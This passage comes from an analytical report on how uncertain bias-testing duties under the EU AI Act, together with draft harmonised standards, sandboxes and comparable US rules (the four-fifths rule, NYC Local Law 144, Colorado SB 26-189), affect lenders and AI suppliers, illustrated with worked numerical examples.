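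The main problem for small firms is that many costs do not shrink with the size of the firm. The €1 million correction in the example is 0.05% of annual turnover for a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, but 1% for a lender with €100 million. Tiplu had only recently become a medium-sized company, and one of its machine learning developers had been helping to interpret the Act for about a year and a half. Some interviewees thought that smaller companies might give up on AI altogether.

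The Act's lower maximum fines for smaller firms make them less likely to over-correct but more likely to ignore the duty when checks are rare. A lender with €100 million in turnover that qualifies for the lower maximum risks a fine of at most €3 million. If that were the whole cost of an adverse finding and the authority examined every system, the expected cost would be €2.7 million for doing nothing, €2.2 million for a moderate correction and €3.3 million for a strong correction, so the lender would make the moderate correction instead of the strong one. But if the authority examined only 15% of systems, doing nothing would have an expected cost of €0.4 million, compared with €1.2 million for the moderate correction. Lost customers and legal fees would raise the cost of an adverse finding and weaken the effect of the lower maximum.

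Careless firms of any size gain most from a vague duty because they can present a weak test as one reasonable reading of the law. People whom a system wrongly rejects may lose out whether firms do too little to correct its bias or stop using it. Stopping harms applicants when the system was fairer than the loan officers it replaced, because those officers then make the decisions again.

### Complaints and conduct

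Both studies chose their participants for variety instead of drawing a representative sample. The German AI Association supported the Bertelsmann study and gave it access to its networks, so companies with strong views on the Act may have been easier to reach. Many participating companies also agreed to be named, and a company that speaks on the record about a law under revision has reason to emphasise its difficulties. FRA had no such link to industry, but it interviewed people soon after the Act's adoption, when many were still waiting for guidance.

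The interviews are convincing evidence that people responsible for high-risk systems feel uncertain, but much weaker evidence that this uncertainty has changed what firms build or sell. Reports of avoidance often come from suppliers describing their customers, who may have had other reasons not to buy. The high-risk rules did not yet apply, so nobody in either study had been fined under them, and the interviewees could only guess how often authorities would check and how strict they would be. In the bank example, those guesses determine whether a firm over-corrects or does nothing.

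Better evidence would come from comparing similar firms whose AI systems do and do not count as high-risk. If uncertainty about the bias duties drives firms away from high-risk AI, recruitment software that ranks applicants should lose market share after December 2027 to software that only writes job descriptions. This comparison would still mix the effect of uncertainty with the cost of the Act's other duties. To separate them, researchers would need a sector or country where an authority had clarified the bias duties while the other duties stayed the same.

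The most direct account in FRA's interviews of what an organisation did comes from one that uses AI in employment. It had measured its system for bias by sex and age. The results made its staff more aware of the problem but led to no new measures or policies. Legal uncertainty may explain this, but so may cost, or a bias that the organisation considered too small to act on.

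## Can technical standards settle the question in advance?

Technical standards can specify how a firm should test for bias and what it should record, but the EU's draft standard on bias leaves the provider to choose the fairness measure and how large a gap to tolerate. That draft is unfinished, and the standards for the AI Act are so late that lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

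### How a standard gains legal force

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on a common way of doing something, such as testing a lift cable. Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated essential requirements and left the details to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. For AI, the steps are as follows:

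1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN.
2. Experts whom the national bodies appoint write a draft in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). Commission officials attend and advise, but they have no vote and do not write the text.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry. Anyone in a member country can comment, and the national bodies vote.
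4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies approve the final text.
5. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can object later, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

Once a standard is published in the Official Journal, providers that follow it have a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats them as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider may use another method, but it must then prove that the method is good enough.

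In the example of the bank choosing a correction, a 40% chance of an adverse finding gave the moderate correction an expected cost of €5 million. If following a standard cut that chance to 5%, the expected cost would fall to €1.5 million, and the bank would no longer have a reason to pay €3 million for the strong correction.

Each harmonised standard contains an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption of conformity covers only what that annex lists. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so in a discrimination case against the bank, the supplier's use of a standard is at most evidence of care.

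### Missed deadlines

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline. It updated the request in June 2025. The European Parliament gives the new deadline as August 2025, while a presentation by the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026. The bias standard was unfinished on both dates.

In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected the use of an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for quality management, because its concept of "risk" and its aims differ fundamentally from those of the Act.

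The first standard to be ready was EN 18286, which specifies the quality management system that a provider needs under Article 17. Its public enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. Too few countries supported the draft, and they represented too small a share of the population. The draft also attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee revised the text, and the Commission published the standard's reference on 14 October 2026.

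EN 18286 can help the software company organise its bias testing, for example by assigning responsibilities and scheduling reviews, but it does not specify what results the tests must show. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and bias as still in preparation. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May.

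### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

In the preamble, European Union lawmakers attribute the delay to missing standards, a lack of guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. They thought applying the duties without these would have raised costs too much, and they urge the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply to the bank's supplier in December 2027 whether or not a bias standard exists.

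The standard on bias may arrive only weeks before the duties begin. Its draft opened for public comment in October 2026. EN 18286 took eight and a half months to get from the end of its enquiry to the Official Journal. If the enquiry on bias closes at the end of January 2027 and the remaining steps take as long, the standard will arrive in mid-October. A supplier that waits for it would then have about seven weeks to choose its measures, collect data, and test and correct its system.

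A provider that has put a type and model of system on the market before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The bank could therefore buy a scoring system in November 2027 that nobody has tested under the Act. The rule may also discourage providers from correcting bias in an old model, since a large enough correction would bring the model under the Act.

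### What the draft on bias requires

The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias that results from the design of the algorithm, according to the official scope given in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This includes bias that is "unwanted by" the provider and the deployer, judged by how they specified the system.

Firms write the specification themselves. If the software company specifies that its score must be equally reliable for men and women, it could treat unequal reliability as unwanted bias and a ten-point gap in approval rates as an accepted feature of the system. The scope adds "in the context of the AI Act", so a firm could not simply declare unlawful discrimination to be wanted. But that phrase refers to the Act, which does not define bias.

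The committee also had trouble with the measures of bias. In June 2025 the convenor of the working group, the Bath mathematician James Davenport, presented an outline of the draft that included the heading "Measures of bias (help welcomed)" (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). His group was not standardising the conditions for using sensitive data, which are now in Article 4a. Those conditions allow firms to use such data but do not require them to, the group had little earlier practice to draw on, and Davenport asked how anybody could standardise words such as "strictly necessary". Small firms had wanted guidance on these conditions.

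The October 2026 draft goes further on measures. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the draft acknowledges a provider cannot optimise all bias metrics at once. The provider must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is longer than the list in the equality directives and includes social origin, language and property. It must choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set its tolerance for error before testing. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

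So the draft prescribes a sequence of steps and lets the provider choose the numbers. The lender refuses 12.5% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 33.3% in group B, but 60% of its refusals are correct in both groups. It could name unreliable refusals as the risk, choose predictive parity as the metric, tolerate a difference of two percentage points and pass. If it also listed the wrongful refusal of creditworthy people as a risk, it would need a metric for that too, and it would fail with any modest tolerance. Its result therefore depends on which risks it lists, and *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* argues that identifying risks to so many different rights itself involves values.

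The draft is quite strict about the burden of proof. Napolitano reports that a provider has to show that its system is acceptable, instead of presuming so until a test proves otherwise. Suppose a provider tolerates a gap of five percentage points between men's and women's approval rates, and in a trial its system approves 60% of 1,000 men and 57% of 1,000 women. The system would pass an ordinary test because these data do not prove that the gap exceeds five points. Under the draft, the provider has to show that the gap is below five points, after allowing for chance. By the usual method, which accepts a 5% risk of error, the true gap could be as large as 6.6 points, so the system fails. With the same approval rates, the provider would need about 3,300 applicants of each sex to pass.

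Small groups make the test harder to pass. If the trial included 1,000 applicants from the majority and 200 from an ethnic minority, the supplier would fail even if its system approved exactly 60% of each group, because the true gap in approval rates could still be over six percentage points. The supplier would have to find more data or set a wider tolerance. A supplier that can choose its own tolerance will be tempted to widen it, although it must do so before the test and give reasons.

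In European standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft requires tests of the data and of the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. The supplier therefore has to examine the system's scores, but need not check the outcomes after the bank sets a cut-off. If a customer raises the cut-off and women's relative chances fall, as in the supermarket example, the required tests might miss it.

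The requirement to test outputs does not settle whether Article 10 covers only data. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity must run the tests either way, but one that uses its own method could still argue that Article 10 does not require them.

### The older documents

Firms that want help before 2027 can use two international documents that CEN and CENELEC have adopted. One, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. It explains bias and fairness, including where unwanted bias comes from, so it would help the bank's staff understand why a model trained on old decisions can disadvantage women.

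CEN-CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (TS 12791, 2024) is a technical specification for treating unwanted bias that a firm has already found. Classification sorts cases into categories, such as likely and unlikely to default, and regression predicts a quantity, such as a loss in euros. The document is meant for organisations of every type and size, so a small lender could use it.

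Neither document gives a firm the presumption of conformity, and TS 12791 does not settle what bias is or how far a firm must reduce it. Davis and Schmidt (2025) observe in *Standardised bias?* that TS 12791 and a European report on data governance both avoid addressing these contested questions directly. A firm can cite the documents as evidence that it followed recognised practice, but an authority can still find the result inadequate.

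### Hard choices and disclosure by default

The Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt expected standards to leave the difficult questions unanswered. They argued that a standards body can decide for itself what a word like "fairness" requires, but a committee of technical experts has no democratic mandate to do so. It can instead record whatever its participants already agree on, as such bodies have tended to do. Where they agree on little, the standard leaves the decision to the developer, and customers may trust the product too much because it complies with a standard.

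The bias profile largely supports this. The committee has agreed on how a provider should document its choice of metric, but not on which metric suits a lender or an employer.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a third option, ethical disclosure by default. A standard would set minimum tests, documentation and public reporting for every provider, and people closer to the system's use would judge the results. For example, the software company would have to publish approval rates, wrongful refusals and missed defaults for each group, regardless of which measure it preferred. The bank could then compare suppliers, and an equality body could decide whether the gaps are acceptable for lending in its country. Wachter and Mittelstadt similarly proposed that courts should receive standard statistics but decide the cases themselves.

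The draft requires documentation but not publication. Napolitano objects that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities, so an applicant cannot learn which fairness objective a system follows or what gap the provider accepted. Disclosure by default would also stop providers from reporting only their best figure. It would do less for their legal certainty, because a provider would know exactly what to measure but not how a court would judge the figures, and rejected applicants would have better evidence against its customers.

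Davis and Schmidt also argue that fairness depends so much on how a system is used that CEN and CENELEC would need many documents to give real help. They see a risk that a standard would be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, add that harmonised standards had never before been used to certify compliance with fundamental rights.

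Under the Commission's checklist for assessing standards, a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible. It should also avoid interpreting the law, and these requirements can conflict. A standard that capped the gap in approval rates at five points would be clear, but it would interpret what is acceptable under the Act. If the standard instead let each provider pick its own cap, it would avoid interpreting the Act but leave a lot of room for choice.

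There is still a good case for standards, even if the committee cannot agree on what fairness is. Davis and Schmidt point out that lawmakers cannot settle every technical detail in a fast-moving field, and that standards bodies can revise their texts faster than a parliament can. A common method would also let the bank compare two suppliers' bias tests, which is impossible if one reports approval rates among men and women and the other reports error rates by age. A start-up with two developers would not have to invent its own procedure, which is what the employers and schools in FRA's interviews were doing. A rule that firms must fix their metrics and tolerances in advance would make fairness hacking harder.

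Standards can remove much of the uncertainty about procedure, since a supplier that skips a required test will know it has fallen short. They leave it just as uncertain whether a tolerance of five points is too wide for a credit score, unless authorities treat any reasoned choice as sufficient. Even Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for the national bodies that enforce equality law, lists ambiguous thresholds among the open problems.

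### Who writes the standards

If a standard settles part of the question, it matters who wrote it. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, described the AI committees as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. But the Commission cites a survey from spring 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21.

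The two claims are hard to compare. The survey drew 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, and ETUC cautions that the responses may not represent the whole committee. The category of independent experts may include consultants who work for technology companies. CEN and CENELEC do not publish experts' affiliations, and their code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing them without consent. Head counts are also a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes years and a large company can pay staff to do it.

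The Commission considers a central role for industry reasonable because firms have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. It also funds organisations that represent other interests, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to consumer representatives and €366,000 to trade unions for their work on all standards, not only those on AI. It accepts that cost, long procedures and a lack of expertise still hold these groups back. Small firms are better placed than one might expect, because their representative, Small Business Standards, leads the working group that produced EN 18286.

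Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, consultants' clients and the committees' minutes. It relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about toy safety, two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read the law.

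The Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. On that reading, people now have a right to see EN 18286, but not the papers behind the draft bias standard, prEN 18283. A campaign group can comment on that draft during the enquiry but cannot find out who argued for letting providers set their own tolerances. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

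### What the Commission can do instead

The Commission told the Ombudsman it might issue guidelines to make up for late standards. Guidelines are quicker to write than standards, but they do not bind courts or give a presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendments require guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The Commission has also drafted a questionnaire for deployers that must assess effects on fundamental rights, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The bank could learn from these documents which questions to answer, but they are unlikely to name an acceptable gap.

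Common specifications are stronger than harmonised standards. Under Article 41, the Commission can write these technical rules if the standards organisations fail to deliver or if their standards do not adequately address fundamental rights. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as with a harmonised standard, and a provider that does not must justify its own solution as equivalent. The Commission could use them to name a fairness measure for uses such as credit scoring, and it would answer to the European Parliament for the choice. When it replied to the Ombudsman, it had no plans to do so but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

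In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new law on standardisation. It would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Small firms welcomed the proposal's aims but want a stronger voice in the process, according to Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). Even four years would be too slow for the AI Act, since work on the bias standard began in November 2024.

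A firm can come closest to an answer in advance by joining a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which it develops or tests a system under an authority's supervision. The software company could present its metric, its tolerance and its reasons, and learn whether the authority objects before the product goes on sale. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it under the Act for breaches during the programme. At the end the company receives a report, which authorities must take into account favourably when they later assess the system.

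Every member state should have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, four months before the duties on credit scoring begin. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, can set up another for those systems, with priority for smaller firms. When a project uses personal data, the data protection authority should take part, which could help a supplier that is unsure whether it may test for ethnic bias.

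Only a few firms can go through a sandbox at the same time, and the authority's view does not bind a court that hears a discrimination claim against the bank. Other lenders will learn how the authority judged the tolerance only if the authority and the software company both agree to publish the report.

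## Would a fixed rule be more predictable?

With a numerical limit, a firm would know in advance whether its figures pass. But the US rules that come closest to such a limit do not determine whether a court would accept those figures. US authorities have tried a numerical threshold, a compulsory calculation and an open-ended standard, and political change has unsettled all three.

### When it pays to decide in advance

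Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) sets out the usual economic analysis. It distinguishes rules from open norms, which it calls "standards", by whether the content of the law is settled before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour tells drivers in advance what the law requires, whereas a ban on driving too fast leaves a court to decide afterwards. Rules cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right answer first. Open norms cost more to follow and apply, because drivers have to guess what is allowed and judges have to work out the answer in each case. The extra cost of writing a rule arises only once, so a rule is worth writing when similar cases are frequent.

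Suppose regulators spent €2 million working out a limit on the gap in refusal rates for consumer loans, and a clear limit saved each lender €50,000 in legal advice and repeated testing. The limit would pay for itself once more than 40 lenders used it. If 1,000 lenders used it, they would save €50 million in total.

Credit scoring and screening job applicants are common enough for this, but the cases also have to be alike. In the Taiwanese loan data, the default rates of men and women were only 3.3 points apart, so a lender that predicted every default correctly would meet a limit of five percentage points without changing any decisions. Even with perfect foresight, the lender with default rates of 20% and 40% would have to make at least 150 wrong decisions among its 2,000 applicants to meet the same limit. It would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not.

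Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as separate from when its content is decided, so lawmakers could write different limits for different kinds of lender. But each limit would then help fewer firms. If regulators divided the 1,000 lenders into 40 types and spent €2 million on a limit for each type, each limit would save its 25 lenders only €1.25 million in total. For a system that only a handful of police forces use, an open norm is probably cheaper from the start.

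### The four-fifths rule

The best-known number in US discrimination law comes from guidelines on hiring tests that federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group as "evidence of adverse impact" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). The lender approves 75% of group A and 50% of group B, a ratio of 0.67, which is below 0.8.

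The guidelines cover hiring and promotion rather than loans, but the arithmetic works for any yes-or-no decision. Applied to the cases in earlier sections, it gives these results:

| Case | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap in points | Ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, groups A and B | 75% | 50% | 25 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Bank, men and women | 60% | 50% | 10 | 0.83 | No |
| Supermarket shortlist, men and women | 20% | 15% | 5 | 0.75 | Yes |
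| National hiring campaign, men and women | 20% | 18% | 2 | 0.90 | No |
| *Seymour-Smith*, men and women | 77.4% | 68.9% | 8.5 | 0.89 | No |

The supermarket's five-point gap fails and the bank's ten-point gap passes because the rule compares proportions, and even a small gap between low rates can produce a low ratio. The *Seymour-Smith* figures in the last row would comfortably pass the four-fifths test, yet three of the five Law Lords found that they showed a considerable disparate impact.

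The bank would also get a different result under the rule if it counted refusals instead of approvals. It refuses 40% of men and 50% of women, so women are 1.25 times as likely to be refused. A lender that approved 99% of one group and 97% of another would have an approval ratio of 0.98, although it refused the second group three times as often.

A ratio below 0.8 does not prove discrimination. It leads to an investigation or supports a claim, and the employer can still justify its test. A low ratio may also be due to chance. If a tool that treats everyone alike picks eight people from ten men and ten women, it will pick three women or fewer about one time in three. Picking three women and five men gives a ratio of 0.6.

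A ratio above 0.8 does not protect the employer either. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The national campaign has a ratio of 0.9, but its gap is almost certainly not due to chance and keeps about 400 women off the shortlist. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, has called its own 0.8 threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

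A low ratio also does not entitle an employer to correct the results. In *Ricci*, the firefighters' case, minority candidates passed the exams at about half the rate of white candidates, but the city still lost after it threw out the results.

An employer can therefore use the number to judge when it is likely to attract attention. Many US employers aim for 0.8 for this reason, but doing so does not give them anything like the EU's presumption of conformity.

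### New York City's compulsory calculation

New York City went further in one respect by making the calculation compulsory. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, this is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the sample median.

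A ratio calculated at the median score can be a poor guide to the ratio at the pass mark an employer uses. The median score on the supermarket's software is about 70, so an audit would report a ratio of roughly 0.92. At the chain's own pass mark of 85, the ratio is 0.75.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 to publish the result and keep using the tool. This makes the duty easy to predict on paper, since the employer only has to commission and publish a calculation. But the published ratio may help a rejected applicant sue under other laws, and federal agencies have not promised to be more lenient with employers that publish.

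*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in autumn 2023, during the rule's first months, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

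Only 11 of the 391 employers had published both. This does not mean that the other 380 broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy the same product and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

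The study counts nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 that employers published. But auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test. Some of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a poor result can be cheaper than publishing it. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 a day for each violation, so a year without publishing costs at most $547,500 for one violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could support a much larger claim.

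Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined.

They also found that the calculation left auditors a lot of freedom. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and one auditor generated the scores at random. Employers may pool their data with other users of the same tool, so an audit may contain little or no data from the employer that publishes it. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. More than half of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible if auditors always divide by the highest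 rate.

Missing data matter even more, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of the 100 people who say they belong to an ethnic group, and another 40 applicants leave the question blank. If all 40 belong to that group, its true selection rate could be anywhere from 36% (50 of 140) to 64% (90 of 140). The ratio of that rate to a 50% rate for another group could then be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.29. Calculated this way, 70% of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8, compared with 28% if the missing people resembled the others.

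The formula is fixed, but the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. To get comparable figures, a city would have to fix those choices too.

Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by a software vendor with an interest in alarming employers, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. It also reports that the city had received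 two complaints in two years. The vendor expects more investigations. As the bank example showed, a clear duty has little effect if a firm expects hardly any checks, and New York's law relies on complaints from applicants who often cannot tell that an employer used a tool.

### Colorado replaces its open norm

Colorado began with an approach closer to the EU's. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. They had to run risk management programmes, and deployers had to assess the impact of their systems every year. A firm that met the Act's requirements was presumed to have taken reasonable care, but the Act did not set a fairness measure or a limit.

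Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Lawmakers moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, and in April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in federal court. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay that date too. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was continuing and that the state had suspended enforcement.

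| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Kept |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Required | Kept, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept, but not for scores or predictions |
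| Human review of the decision | Required if feasible | Kept "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to put things right |

The new law contains several fixed rules that a lender can plan for, such as the 30-day deadline for an explanation and the three-year period for keeping records. It also removed the duty whose content was uncertain, but claimants can still sue under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law. Compliance with the new law is no defence, so a lender that sends every notice on time could still lose a case over its approval rates.

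The statute settles how developers and deployers share fault for discrimination, which is awkward under EU law. In a discrimination case about a covered system, the court must divide fault between them according to their share in the violation, so the supermarket chain would not have to bear the whole cost of its supplier's choice. The law also voids contract terms that protect either firm from the consequences of its own discrimination.

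The duties apply only if a system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Lawmakers left this central term open. The state's attorney general must write rules under the new law by 1 January 2027 and can use them to clarify the term. He published a first draft in August 2026 and an interim one on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October. He had apparently not issued a final version by the end of November.

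The interim draft includes a presumption meant to make the term predictable. The system's output about a person is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at the output and the decision agreed with it. A firm can rebut this, for instance by showing that its staff independently reviewed substantial information.

In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A careful loan officer would trigger it every time they reached the same conclusion as an accurate system. The presumption is easy to apply because it ignores the officer's reasons, but this also means it will sometimes be wrong, which is Kaplow's problem of over-inclusive rules. The Chamber would prefer a test of whether the output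 played a "significantly larger role", which is vaguer and probably more favourable to business.

The Chamber also wants the first duties to take effect at least 12 months after the rules are final. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replies that this statement gives no examples and does not bind the attorney general later. Other objections concern the duties to name each source of personal data and to show people their scores. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banking and technology groups made similar complaints about timing and overlap with existing law, while the consumer groups around EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules.

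A firm that operates in several states has to repeat this exercise for each. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's. They apply only if a system substantially replaces human decision-making (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), whereas Colorado's law can cover a tool that assists a loan officer. California also exempts some hiring tools from the duty to offer an opt-out if they work "without unlawfully discriminating". An employer that wants to use this exemption therefore has to decide what counts as unlawful discrimination, which neither state's new rules define.

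### Changes in federal policy

Some uncertainty comes from politics rather than the wording of a law. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close the disparate impact complaints it was still investigating. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping the concept from its rules on credit, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own regulations against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

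A ratio of 0.67 still falls below the threshold in the four-fifths rule, but an employer with that ratio is now much less likely to hear from a federal agency. A firm could read the guidelines, calculate the ratio correctly and still misjudge its risk, because the risk depends on what the agencies do with the figure.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal law on employment discrimination in 1991, and workers and job applicants can still sue under it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected applicants are bringing disparate impact claims against the company that sells the screening software. State laws also remain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows five years for a lawsuit, so a lender's credit decision from 2026 could come before a court in 2031, when another administration will be in office. Whether that Act covers disparate impact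 is disputed.

A firm that must choose a system now is probably safest assuming that disparate impact will matter again. A firm that stopped measuring its ratios in 2025 would save little money and have no records to defend itself with.

Open norms have the same problem. Colorado dropped its duty of reasonable care before any firm had to meet it, and a firm that had prepared an impact assessment for June 2026 was no longer required to have one. The EU has kept the substance of its duties but postponed them by 16 months.

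### Meeting the number

If lawmakers made the four-fifths rule binding on lenders, a ratio of 0.8 or more would be lawful and anything lower would not. The lender with a ratio of 0.67 would know that it was breaking the law, and it could comply in several ways.

| Change | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Approve 100 more people in B | 750 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
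| Refuse 125 more people in A | 625 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Discourage 200 weak applicants in B from applying | 750 of 1,000 | 500 of 800 | 0.83 |

Only the first of these changes gives anyone in group B a loan. The second makes group A worse off and helps no one. The third could be as simple as an online "check your chances" page and changes only who counts as an applicant, yet it produces the best ratio. The lender could also split one loan product into two, or choose a favourable month for the test.

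Even the first change is legally risky if the lender makes it by setting a lower cut-off for group B. A binding ratio would then push firms towards a correction that discrimination law may forbid, unless lawmakers created an exception for it.

A lender could also meet the 0.8 ratio while refusing creditworthy people in group B far more often than in group A, and it would no longer have a legal reason to check. Under the EU's open norm, a lender that ignored this difference would at least risk questions from an authority.

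A fixed ratio removes some uncertainty. A lender, even a small one without lawyers, would know which measure to calculate and what result to reach. It would still have to find out which groups to compare, how to treat applicants who do not state their ethnic origin, and whether the law covers its system. New York's experience suggests that coverage can matter more than the formula, since most employers there never got as far as the calculation.

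A numerical threshold does less harm when it only triggers further questions, as the four-fifths rule was designed to do. A firm just above 0.8 gains little from manipulating the figure, because an agency or a claimant can still examine how the firm arrived at it. But the firm won't know whether its reasons were good enough until a court decides.

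## How have courts and regulators judged particular systems?

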